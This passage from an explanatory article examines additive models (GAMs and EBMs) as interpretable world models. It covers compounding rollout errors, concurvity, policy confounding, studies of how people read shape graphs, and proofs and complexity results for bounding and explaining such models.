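| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 6% | 2,395 | 1% |

The regression columns are more relevant because a world model usually predicts numbers. LightGBM's lead over the EBM implies that it wins about 89 per cent of regression comparisons, against 66 per cent in classification. But its margin is usually small, and the shortfalls suggest that the EBM's regression errors are roughly 7 per cent larger. Replacing straight lines with an EBM's curves and pairwise terms improves accuracy much more than switching from the EBM to LightGBM.

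Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found a similar contrast among interpretable models alone. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, clearly led on 137 regression datasets, but most methods' scores overlapped on 79 classification datasets. Studies that rely on classification may therefore understate how much the choice of model matters.

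The strongest black boxes have also improved. LightGBM was only 37 points behind the leader in the first TabArena ranking, in June 2025, but 547 points behind by November 2026. Claims that GAMs match black boxes mostly rest on comparisons with older models. However, much of the gap between an EBM and Kumo-Tabular must come from something other than additivity, because LightGBM can represent interactions among many inputs and is still far behind.

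### From one step to many

All these benchmarks score single predictions made from recorded inputs. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on world models for drones, points out that in a rollout, the model predicts from a state that its earlier errors have shifted.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard argument for how errors grow. Let e be the error in the current predicted state. Two things contribute to the error at the next step. The model would make some error, at most ε, even if it started from the correct state. It also passes on the existing error, multiplied by at most L, the largest factor by which the model can stretch the difference between two states in one step. Therefore

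next error ≤ L × e + ε

Starting with no error, the error after K steps is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Stretching factor L | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 1,378 |

These are upper limits, and real errors may be much smaller. But a benchmark score contains no information about L, so two models with equal scores can behave very differently in a rollout. The score is also an average over recorded inputs, while ε has to cover every state the rollout visits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives compounding error as a reason many practical methods keep rollouts short.

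A missing interaction is especially troublesome because its errors tend to repeat. Random errors partly cancel over a rollout, but an error from a missing interaction keeps its sign for as long as the system stays in the same conditions. Suppose a population of x thousand animals multiplies by a factor y at each step. In the data, x is uniform between 1 and 3, and y is independent of it and uniform between 0.8 and 1.2. The best additive prediction of the next population is

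x + 2y − 2

The additive model explains 98.9 per cent of the variance, which would look excellent on a benchmark. For a population of 2,000 and a growth factor of 1.2, it predicts the next population exactly, at 2,400. But if the growth factor stays at 1.2, the real population grows by 20 per cent per step and reaches about 12,400 after ten steps, while the model adds 400 per step and predicts 6,000. With a factor of 0.8, about 215 animals remain after ten steps, but the model predicts minus 2,000. A logarithmic scale would remove the interaction between population and growth factor, but you could not tell from the one-step score that the model needs one.

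The stretching factor, too, explains only part of the error in a rollout. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) tracks how later steps transform each error. In tests on an image-based world model, a linear approximation of this process accounted for less and less of the total error as rollouts got longer.

One way to avoid feeding errors back is to train a separate model for each horizon, including one that predicts the state ten steps ahead directly. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) notes that this partly avoids the problem and has worked well in predictive control. But it suits additive models badly, because several additive steps in a row generally produce interactions. A direct ten-step GAM can therefore have an unavoidable error even when a one-step GAM is exact.

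Another option is to keep the one-step model but train it on whole rollouts, as Keçeci and Kumbasar did with xFODE. Their multi-step tests are closer to what a planner needs than any of the static benchmarks, and the additive model did roughly as well in them as a neural network. But each system had only one or two outputs, so there is still little evidence of how much accuracy additive models lose over long rollouts in larger systems.

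## Can an auditor trust the curves?

An additive model can predict well, even over long rollouts, and still have curves that don't match how the system works. The graph of a shape function shows exactly what the model computes from an input. An auditor also wants to know what that input does in the world, which the graph may not show, because several very different sets of curves may fit the same records.

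### How credit moves between curves

Concurvity makes it unclear how much of an outcome to credit to each input. Zhang and colleagues define it as the existence of functions h1 to hd for which, over the data,

hi(xi) ≈ sum of hj(xj) over all the other inputs j

where hi is not just a constant. For any number Δ, an analyst can then add Δ × hi to the curve for input i and subtract Δ × hj from each of the other curves. The additions and subtractions cancel, so the predictions hardly change, but the graphs do. If the match is exact, the predictions do not change at all, and Δ can be as large as the analyst likes.

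A table of correlations may not reveal this problem. In a test by Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, the first input, x1, followed a bell curve around zero, the second, x2, was the absolute value of x1, and the outcome equalled x2. The two inputs have a correlation of zero, even though x1 determines x2. A model can fit the outcome perfectly with the curves 0 and x2, with |x1| and 0, or with 5|x1| and −4x2. From the last pair, an auditor would conclude that the two inputs have strong and opposite effects.

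When the match is only approximate, the data do determine the curves, but small prediction errors can hide large errors in the graphs. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a limit for a sum of two functions, assuming that the true effects are additive:

average squared error of either curve ≤ average squared error of the predictions / (1 − ρ²)

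The prediction error here excludes random noise. The number ρ is the highest correlation between any function of one input and any function of the other. The squared error of a curve can be 5.3 times the squared prediction error if ρ is 0.9, and 50 times if ρ is 0.99. So when ρ is 0.99, a curve can typically be off by 0.07 even if the predictions are typically off by only 0.01.

With a small dataset, one input's neural network may also be flexible enough to fit every training record. It can then reproduce another input's contribution record by record, even if the two inputs are independent.

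### Two sets of inputs with similar errors

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the ambiguity on artificial data with seven inputs. The outcome was

y = 2x1² + x5³ + 2 sin(x6) + noise

The input x5 was itself x3² plus a little noise, so x3⁶ is a good substitute for x5³. They trained neural additive models on three sets of inputs, five times each:

| Inputs | Typical error on test data |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
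| x1, x5, x6 (those in the formula) | 0.528 |
| x1, x3, x6 | 0.539 |

The noise alone has a typical size of 0.5, so all three models are close to the best possible. The correct set of three inputs did better than the substitute by 0.011, about as much as the error varied between training runs. An analyst with only these scores would have little reason to prefer either set.

The choice matters when someone intervenes. If an engineer changes x5 directly while x3 stays the same, the outcome will change, but the model that uses x3 has no input for x5 and will predict no change.

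### An interaction hidden in the curves

Missing interactions also distort the graphs. Zhang and colleagues used the function

f = min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2

with two bell-shaped inputs that have a correlation of 0.9. A production line with two machines in a row works like this. The slower machine limits the output, and running either machine faster costs a little. Speeding up the slower machine by one unit gains 0.9, as long as it remains the slower one. Speeding up the faster machine loses 0.1.

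The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so the function is also

f = 0.4x1 + 0.4x2 − |x1 − x2|/2

The last term contains the interaction. It varies little because the two speeds are usually close, so the best additive fit is almost exactly two straight lines, each with a slope of 0.4. If both inputs have a variance of 1, this fit explains 97 per cent of the variance. But the true slope is 0.9 for the slower machine and −0.1 for the faster one, so the fitted slope is only their average and is wrong for both machines at every setting. A planner using this fit would predict a gain from speeding up the faster machine, when the actual result would be a loss.

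### The concurvity penalty

Siems and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity during training. Their method adds a penalty to the prediction error:

λ × average over all pairs of inputs of |correlation between fi(xi) and fj(xj)|

The penalty applies to correlation between the curves' contributions rather than between the inputs. Curves that cancel each other out, such as 5|x1| and −4x2, have strongly correlated contributions, so the penalty discourages them.

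The researchers trained neural additive models on Californian house prices from 60 random starting points, with and without the penalty. Without it, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. The penalty made both curves nearly flat and reduced how much the importance scores varied between runs, but it raised the typical test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. For closely related inputs such as latitude and longitude, the importance scores still fell into two groups, apparently because some runs selected one input and some selected the other.

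A model can satisfy the penalty without separating the effects. If two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model use one and ignore the other, and nothing in the data favours either choice. Zhang and colleagues point out that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. A rising line for one input and a U-shaped curve for the other can have a correlation of zero even if the inputs are almost equal. When they applied the penalty to the function with the minimum, the curves became less correlated but remained dependent, and each input's contribution was still hard to see. They suggest penalising every kind of dependence.

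Pfeuffer and colleagues object that decorrelating the contributions changes what the model estimates, and a stronger penalty of that kind would not fix this. Suppose the true formula is y = x1 + x2, and the inputs have equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. The correct curves are two rising lines whose contributions also have a correlation of 0.9, so a strong penalty rules out the correct answer. If both curves are straight lines, the only way to reach zero correlation is to flatten one of them. The other then gets a slope of 1.9, and the model still explains 95 per cent of the variance. Its graphs are stable and easy to read, but they show no effect for one input and nearly twice the true effect for the other.

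### Different algorithms, different graphs

An analyst's choice of fitting method also affects the curves. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, the four best methods had average AUCs within about 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their graphs sometimes led to opposite conclusions.

The COMPAS dataset contains records of defendants in Florida, including whether they reoffended. A spline model's graph showed a strong effect of race, while a slightly more accurate variant of the EBM showed almost none. This variant always fits the next tree to whichever input helps most, instead of cycling through the inputs. When race is correlated with more useful inputs, its effect can appear in their graphs instead. The flat graph for race therefore does not mean that the predictions are free of racial bias. Methods also disagreed about length of stay. The spline model showed the risk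 of reoffending rising steeply with it, while a third method, which penalises jumps, found no effect.

Methods also differ in how well they fit sudden changes. In intensive-care records, an EBM showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332 on a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood. The drop was an artefact of missing data. Staff had usually not taken this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The spline model could not fit such a narrow drop, so it lowered the curve around 332 as well and underestimated the risk of other patients.

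Jagged curves can mislead too. The EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. The researchers attributed the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively at those thresholds. But when they generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, tree-based methods still produced a drop near 175 and a jump near 225. A dip at a round number is therefore a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of a treatment threshold.

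Different methods can also agree. Di Cecco compared four ways of fitting an additive model and found very similar curves, even though one method produces stepped curves and others produce smooth ones. Di Cecco concludes that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. This seems too strong, since a spline with a limited number of joins rounds off a narrow drop however long it is trained. Di Cecco also warns that the agreement may not extend to strongly correlated inputs, which are common in recordings of a moving system.

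### State variables that move together

The laws of motion can create concurvity by themselves. When the car in Mountain Car coasts, it trades speed for height. Throughout one swing, away from the walls,

velocity² ≈ C − 0.00167 × sin(3 × position)

where C depends on where the car started and how fast. A function of velocity is therefore almost equal to a function of position. An analyst who has recorded only this swing can add velocity² to the velocity curve, add 0.00167 × sin(3 × position) to the position curve and subtract C from the baseline. The predictions for the swing hardly change. But the velocity graph gains a U-shaped effect that does not exist, and the position graph gains a false wave two-thirds as high as the pull of gravity.

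Swings from other heights would help, unlike a longer recording of the same swing, because each swing has its own value of C and no single pair of curves can cancel out in all of them. This is one reason GRADE did better with more starting points.

### Actions that follow the state

Actions cause a similar problem, because the driver chose them for a reason. A good way to climb the hill in Mountain Car is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. If every record comes from a driver who does this, the action always matches the direction of motion.

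Suppose the analyst has already subtracted the effect of gravity. In thousandths, the remaining change in velocity is +1 when the car moves right and accelerates right, and −1 when it moves left and accelerates left. Three of the possible models are:

| Model | Effect of moving right (left is the opposite) | Effect of accelerating right (left is the opposite) | Prediction for moving right and accelerating left |
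|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Engine has no effect | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Engine works backwards | +3 | −2 | +5 |

All three fit every record exactly. A planner with the last model would accelerate left to make the car go right.

One accurate record of the car moving right and accelerating left is enough to reject both wrong models. The simplest way to get such records is to choose some actions at random. Suppose a coin toss between left and right replaces the driver's choice in a share q of the steps. If the car moves in each direction equally often, the correlation between direction and action falls to 1 − q. With noisy records, estimating the engine's effect to a given precision then takes

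1 / (1 − (1 − q)²)

times as many records as with fully random actions. That is 50 times as many if one action in a hundred is random, 5.3 times if one in ten is, and 1.3 times if half are. A small amount of randomness is thus very valuable, and the driver can leave it out where a wrong action would be dangerous, though the effect of the action there then remains an extrapolation.

### When the reason for an action is missing

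The analyst in this example at least knew which way the car was moving. Often the records leave out whatever the person or policy was responding to. Pfeuffer and colleagues give a formula for the result. If the true effects are additive and a variable z is missing, a flexible model fitted to x alone learns

true effect of x + average effect of z among records with that x

Suppose a heater warms a room by 1 degree an hour and cold weather cools it by 2. Half of the recorded hours are cold, but the model has no input for the weather. A caretaker runs the heater in nine out of ten cold hours and in one out of ten mild ones.

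| Who controls the heater | Average change, heater on | Average change, heater off | Apparent effect of the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 | −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Coin toss | 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 | −0.5 × 2 = −1 | +1 |

In the caretaker's records, the heater appears to cool the room, and more records of the same kind would only make the analyst more certain of this. If a coin toss decides when the heater runs, cold hours are equally common whether it is on or off, so the comparison gives the right answer even though nobody recorded the weather. The pneumonia model made a related error about asthma because it was missing a variable for treatment.

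In the caretaker's building, a model that included the weather would also get the heater right. But a policy can make a necessary input look useless. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding and illustrates it with a maze in which the final reward depends on a signal at the start and on where the agent ends up. Predicting the reward requires both when the agent moves at random, but when it follows the best policy, its location already reflects the signal, so the location alone is enough. An analyst who removed inputs that looked unnecessary under that policy would drop the signal, and the model would fail as soon as the agent moved differently.

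Adding inputs can also do harm. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that programs that learn to copy an expert's actions can perform worse when given more information, because the extra inputs may predict what the expert did without being the reason for it. It proposes intervening, either by trying actions in the environment or by asking the expert what to do in chosen situations. These programs learn policies rather than dynamics, but a world model trained on an expert's records faces the same difficulty.

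### Predictive and causal curves

A predictive curve shows how the expected next state differs between records with different values of an input. A causal curve shows what would happen if someone changed that input and left the others alone. In the caretaker's records, −0.6 is a correct prediction for anyone who sees the heater running and knows nothing about the weather, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to switch the heater on.

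*Breaking Habits* (2025), which also studies policy confounding, formalises this distinction with the do-operator, a notation for setting a variable rather than observing it. The test compares the expected reward in the states a policy visits with the expected reward over all states that share the recorded values. If the two differ, the policy has confounded the description of the state.

The predictive and causal readings of a world model's action curves agree when the inputs include everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome, and the records contain enough different actions in similar states. Randomising the actions satisfies both conditions. It does not make the state curves causal, because the state variables still move together, and it does not remove the error from a missing interaction. Pfeuffer and colleagues' method corrects for measured variables, but they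 note that a causal reading would need further assumptions, including that no unmeasured variable affects both the input and the outcome.

### How well people read the graphs

Even a correct causal curve is useful only if the auditor understands it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted which Americans had high incomes. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP, a tool that divides each prediction of a black-box model among its inputs. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the age graph.

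On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the 11 questioned the spike at age 38. Three noticed a simple case of concurvity, in which two inputs recorded the same information about education and the model split the effect between them. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user admitted not knowing why age 38 should matter so much, but decided it made sense because the graph clearly showed it.

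Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. When asked what the vertical axis of a single-input graph meant, 1.9 per cent explained it correctly and 7.5 per cent partly. Another 43 per cent only repeated the label, and the rest misunderstood the axis. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users. For about half of the participants, the researchers had swapped the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. Those participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions or to advise against using it. About two-thirds of all participants considered the model ready for use. People with more experience were more cautious.

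The number of graphs also matters. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) asked 305 people to memorise explanations of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 inputs, and reading time rose with the number of line graphs. In their main experiment, 398 people each saw one of three models: a full GAM with 12 inputs, a short list of linear weights, or a mixture of a few curves and some weights. Readers of the full GAM took the longest and were the least accurate when drawing the effects from memory.

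However, when the same readers could see the graphs again, they gave the most accurate answers to questions about how changing one input would change the price. An auditor who can look up each curve may therefore cope with many of them, but comparing curves and spotting contradictions also depend on memory. About four in five people who tried to enter the main experiment failed a screening test, so the participants were also unusually good at reading charts. Nobody in these studies had to read nearly as many curves as the 120 in a world model with ten state variables and two actions.

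People find curves with more peaks and dips harder to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading 144 curves. The number of peaks and dips explained 86 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. The study did not measure how many mistakes people made. Smoothing the curves would make an audit less tiring, but it can also remove a warning sign such as the drop at 332.

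A feeling of understanding is poor evidence that a graph is right. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) used 92 EBMs that predicted bicycle rentals about equally well. Some left out the wind speed or the day of the week, some forced a curve to only rise or only fall, and some had more pairwise terms than others. The 108 participants reported understanding the models well, whether or not the program had adapted the choice of model to them. Two participants could therefore both feel that they understood bicycle rentals when only one had seen a graph that included wind speed.

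Too much detail can even make people less critical of a model. Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see a model's inner workings were sometimes more likely to follow it when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

### The case for readable models

Defenders of additive models reply that an opaque model has the same faults and hides them. The faults are indeed not specific to GAMs. The formula for a missing variable applies to any flexible model. Pfeuffer and colleagues, who developed it for deep networks, cite networks that diagnose disease partly from rulers or markings in medical images, and networks that can infer a patient's sex from a brain scan and use it as a shortcut. A black-box world model trained on the caretaker's records would also predict that the heater cools the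 room, but it would have no heater curve to make anyone suspicious.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* uses this argument to recommend models that spread credit over many inputs. Graphs of these models are more likely to reveal a bias, which people can then investigate. The survey by Kaur and colleagues also supports the defenders, since GAM users read their graphs more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users did. When the researchers swapped the input names, GAM users had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did.

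The reply is a good reason to prefer a GAM to an equally accurate black box, but it does not show that the GAM is safe. A visible error helps only if someone notices it, and most of the data scientists in the first study accepted the spike at 38. Concurvity can also produce misleading graphs that look normal, such as two smooth curves that share one effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore urge caution about calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical applications.

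They recommend giving experts several equally good models instead of one. For the world model with 120 curves, five versions would mean 600 graphs. Overlaying the five versions of each curve on one graph would keep the total at 120 and show which curves the data leave uncertain. It would not reveal the error about the heater, because every version trained on the caretaker's records would contain that error.

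## What can be proved about an additive dynamics model?

People who audit a model by eye often miss what is wrong with a graph. A computer can prove some properties of an additive model for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has recorded. Such a proof is only about what the model predicts and doesn't show that its curves are right.

### Exact bounds for one step

Let each input vary within its own interval, so that the possible inputs form a box. Over that box,

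max of (f1(x1) + … + fd(xd)) = max f1 + … + max fd

Over a box of inputs, an additive model's maximum equals its intercept plus the sum of its curves' maxima. No curve exceeds its own maximum, so the model cannot exceed this total, and it can reach the total because the inputs in a box vary independently, which lets every curve be at its maximum at the same time. The same holds for minima. With a link function, the analyst finds the bounds on the additive scale and then converts them with the inverse link.

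In Mountain Car, suppose the position is between −0.6 and −0.4, the velocity is between −0.01 and 0.01, and the action can be anything. The velocity curve then contributes at most 0.01 to the next velocity, the engine at most 0.001 and gravity at most 0.00057. The next velocity is therefore at most 0.01157, and some state and action within these ranges reach this value. The same method gives a minimum of −0.01191.

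With 12 inputs and 100 possible values for each, this calculation takes 1,200 evaluations. Checking every combination would take 10²⁴.

Adding the maximum of each term is guaranteed to give the exact maximum of the sum only if each input appears in just one term. In xy − x, for example, x appears in both terms. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0, so adding the maxima gives a bound of 1. But the expression equals x(y − 1), which is never above 0. An input to a GA2M can likewise appear in both a curve and a heat map, so adding up the extremes of all the terms gives a safe bound that may be far too loose.

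### Why the bounds loosen over a rollout

To bound a rollout, a program can compute the box that contains the next state, use it as the input to the next step, and repeat. A model that rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step shows what goes wrong:

x′ = (x − y)/√2

y′ = (x + y)/√2

Both rules are additive. If x and y start between −1 and 1, the largest possible x′ is √2, reached from (1, −1), and the largest possible y′ is also √2, reached from (1, 1). Each bound is exact, but no starting point reaches both. The possible next states form a diamond, and the box around it has four corners that the system cannot reach. Computing the following step's bounds from the whole box includes those corners, which extends the bounds to 2.

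| Steps | Largest x according to the boxes | True largest x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 1 |

The box grows by a factor of √2 at every step. Ten rotations of 45 degrees amount to a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself, so the true range after ten steps is again −1 to 1. By then the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set. A rotation leaves the distance between any two states unchanged, so the growth comes from describing the possible states by a separate interval for each variable, which discards how the variables move together.

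Mountain Car has the same problem. A coasting car that starts at rest within 0.001 of the bottom of the valley stays within about 0.001 of it, rolling back and forth with a full swing about every 72 steps. After one swing, the boxes extend about 0.15 from the bottom, because at every step they include a car that is at the edge of the position range and moving outwards at the highest speed in the velocity range.

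For the rotation, the analyst can easily avoid this problem by combining the ten steps into one formula, x → −y and y → x, and bounding that. This works because the shape functions are straight lines. When they are curved, predictions over two or more steps generally contain interactions, so the sum of the maxima is no longer exact.

### Tighter bounds

One remedy is to divide the starting box into smaller boxes and follow each separately. In the rotation example, dividing each side into k equal parts lowers the ten-step bound from 32 to 1 + 31/k. The bound comes within 10 per cent of the true value when k = 310, which requires 96,100 boxes. If ten state variables each needed 310 intervals, there would be about 8 × 10²⁴ boxes.

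Another remedy is to use shapes that can tilt, such as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by moving up to a full length forwards or backwards along each of several arrows. The starting square has two arrows, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each step of the rotation turns both arrows, and after ten steps they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which gives the exact range of −1 to 1. For a curved shape function, the program substitutes a straight line and adds a small arrow to cover the difference. Additivity helps because each line only has to fit one curve over one interval. The method works well while the intervals are short and the curves are smooth, but no straight line closely fits a sudden stop at a wall.

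A third approach replaces the rollout with a map of which regions lead to which. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, describe repeated bounding as potentially very expensive and do the hard work in advance:

1. Divide the state space into cells, splitting a cell further if it contains a large enough share of the data.
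2. For each cell, bound the states that the model can reach in one step.
3. Draw an arrow to every cell that overlaps those states.
4. Check the required properties on the resulting graph.

The method has been applied to a neural network that models human handwriting. With an additive model, computing the bounds for each cell would only require adding up the extremes of the curves. If no path of arrows leads from the starting cell to an unsafe one, the model never enters the unsafe cell, however long the rollout. The bounds cannot grow without limit because every step starts from a cell of fixed size. But each step also includes states in that cell that the previous step could not have reached, so the graph may contain unsafe paths that the model never takes.

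Slow movement causes another difficulty. If a car needs several steps to cross a cell, the cell has an arrow to itself. The graph then allows the car to stay there forever, so nobody can prove that it reaches the flag. Yang and colleagues suggest using sampled trajectories to remove such arrows. This does not affect a proof that the car avoids an unsafe cell, but a claim that it eventually leaves a cell then depends on samples.

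To extend a proof from the model to the real system, the analyst needs a bound ε on the difference between them. Yang and colleagues show that an arrow also holds for the real system if the predicted states fit inside the next cell with a margin of ε on every side. For an additive model, ε must cover both the errors in the curves and the largest missing interaction, so a useful guarantee for Mountain Car would have to exclude the region near the left-hand wall.

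### Which questions are easy to answer

Besides bounds, an auditor may want to prove which inputs guarantee a prediction whatever values the others take. How hard this is depends on the type of curve.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the model. A problem in polynomial time is one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of that size, which usually makes it practical. Three harder classes matter here:

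- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. For "can this curve exceed 5?", the proof is an input at which it does.
- **coNP** contains problems in which a "no" has such a proof. For "does this curve always stay below 5?", one counterexample is enough.
- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many combinations of inputs raise the prediction above 5.

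A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. All known methods for solving problems that are hard for these classes take exponential time in the worst case.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, classified several such questions for GAMs. Most of them concern a model that gives a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", depending on whether its sum passes a threshold. With continuous inputs, their results are:

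| Question | Spline GAMs | Neural additive models and boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Does fixing these inputs guarantee the verdict? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that could change it? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does this input never affect any verdict? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
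| What is this input's Shapley value for a numerical prediction? | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
| What share of the possible inputs keeps the verdict? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first three questions are the most useful for dynamics. For example, an engineer may want to know whether accurate speed and steering readings guarantee that a car stays in its lane, whatever the other sensors report. The answer to the third question is the smallest number of faulty sensors that could turn a correct warning into a false all-clear. A world model predicts numbers rather than classes, but the engineer can ask whether a prediction stays within a tolerance δ. Bassan and colleagues note that this version is about as hard to answer as the original.

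All three questions depend on the highest and lowest points of each curve. Each piece of a cubic spline has at most two turning points, and a formula gives them. The curve of a one-input ReLU network is made of straight pieces, but their number can double with every layer. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this doubling to prove that the highest point can be hard to find. The proof constructs a network that converts a number into binary digits, treats each digit as a yes-or-no choice, and counts how many conditions on a list the choices satisfy. Finding the curve's highest point then means finding the choices that satisfy the most conditions, which is a well-known hard problem. With 50 digits, there are about 10¹⁵ sets of choices to compare, too many for any plot to show. Trained curves are unlikely to be this complicated, but unless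 P = NP, no method can be fast for every network.

The hardness result for boosted trees seems too pessimistic for EBMs as software usually builds them. Each curve in such an EBM is a step function with at most one more level than its trees have thresholds. A curve built from 5,000 trees with two thresholds each therefore has at most 10,001 levels, which a program can list. The hardness result may depend on a more general definition of these models.

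An input has no effect on a numerical prediction if its curve is flat. If the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley value, which measures its share of the credit for a prediction, is the height of its curve at the input's value minus the curve's average height. An analyst who has centred the curves on the training data can therefore estimate the Shapley value by reading that height from the graph.

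The last question does matter to anyone who wants the probability of an accident, and it is hard even for splines. With 30 independent components that each work or fail, and that each add a different load when they fail, a simple program has to check about a billion combinations to find the exact probability of an overload. If the loads are rounded to whole kilograms, up to 1,000 each, a program can instead go through the components one at a time and record how many combinations give each total, which takes fewer than a million table entries. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz prove that a method of this kind works when each input has only a few possible values and the model's numbers have limited precision.

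Restricting each input to a few values also makes the first three questions easy for every type of curve. An analyst could round each of 12 inputs to one of 256 values and store the curves as tables. Finding all the extremes would then take 3,072 evaluations for each predicted variable. The planner would have to use the rounded model too, because the proof would not cover the original.

### The smallest set that guarantees a prediction

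*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives a practical method for answering the second question in the table. A set of inputs is a sufficient explanation if keeping them at their current values guarantees the same verdict, even if every other input moves by up to a chosen distance. The full set of inputs always qualifies, so the aim is to find the smallest set that does.

Suppose a model predicts a speed 10 km/h below the limit, and sensor error in its five inputs could raise the prediction by at most 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 km/h respectively. It is best to release the least influential inputs first. Releasing the first three raises the speed by at most 6 km/h, but also releasing the fourth could raise it by 11 km/h and break the limit. The smallest explanation therefore consists of the two inputs worth 5 and 8 km/h.

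Existing methods for neural networks also release inputs one at a time, but the order may be poor. If they release the input worth 8 first, they can then release only one more, worth either 1 or 2. The explanation is left with three inputs, which is more than necessary even though none of the three can be released.

Ranking works because the most that an input can add does not depend on the other inputs. The difficulty is that these amounts are unknown when the curves are neural networks. The method finds them with a verifier, a program that proves a statement about a network for every input in a range or finds an exception:

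1. For each curve, start with a rough interval that contains its worst value.
2. Use the verifier to check whether the curve ever passes the middle of the interval, and keep the half that contains the worst value.
3. Repeat until the intervals for different inputs no longer overlap, which gives the ranking. The program can process all the curves in parallel.
4. Search the ranking for the point at which releasing one more input would break the guarantee. Halving the list each time takes only about log n checks of the whole model for n inputs.

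Trying every subset of 30 inputs would take about a billion checks. The new method needs at most a number of verifier calls proportional to the size of the model in bits, and it reaches this limit only if two inputs have almost exactly the same influence. In practice, about three calls per curve were often enough. Each call can still be slow, because verifying a network is NP-hard.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues compared their method with two that release inputs one at a time, either in a fixed order or starting with those to which the model is least sensitive. The results are averages over 50 cases for each dataset:

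| Dataset | New method | Fixed order | Least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 30 inputs | 4.0 inputs, 36 s | 16.6 inputs, 635 s | 16.3 inputs, 637 s |
| Credit, 20 inputs | 3.8 inputs, 133 s | 12.4 inputs, 474 s | 3.8 inputs, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans, 23 inputs | 5.6 inputs, 318 s | 15.6 inputs, 146 s | 9.5 inputs, 250 s |

The new method gave the smallest explanations on all three datasets but was the slowest on the home-equity loans. At two minutes per prediction, explaining a 200-step rollout with ten state variables would take almost three days. Explaining the same rollout should take very little time with splines, which need no verifier.

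Replacing each verifier call with samples at 1,000 evenly spaced points cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds, but only 31 per cent of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25 per cent on the home-equity loans were actually sufficient, because the points missed peaks and dips. A graph drawn from sampled points can miss them too, so an auditor should not take a safety bound from a plot of a neural curve.

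### What interactions do to the proofs

A world model of a car or a robot will probably need some interactions. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that the smallest explanation is no longer easy to find when a neural additive model includes terms with several inputs, even if each term has at most a fixed number of inputs. In the worst case, the problem is as hard as for a general neural network.

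The relevant class, Σ₂ᴾ, contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible response?" Here, the choice is which inputs to fix, and the responses are all the values the other inputs could take. Unlike in NP, a "yes" answer has no quick check, because a checker must still rule out every response. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no method can solve every case with a polynomial number of verifier calls.

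In the proof, each term of the model outputs 1 if its few inputs match a certain pattern and 0 otherwise. The model adds these outputs and subtracts one half, so its score is positive if at least one pattern matches. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a match is already known to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The theorem does not specify how many inputs per term are enough to make the problem this hard, so it does not settle whether the problem is easier for a GA2M, whose terms each take at most two inputs.

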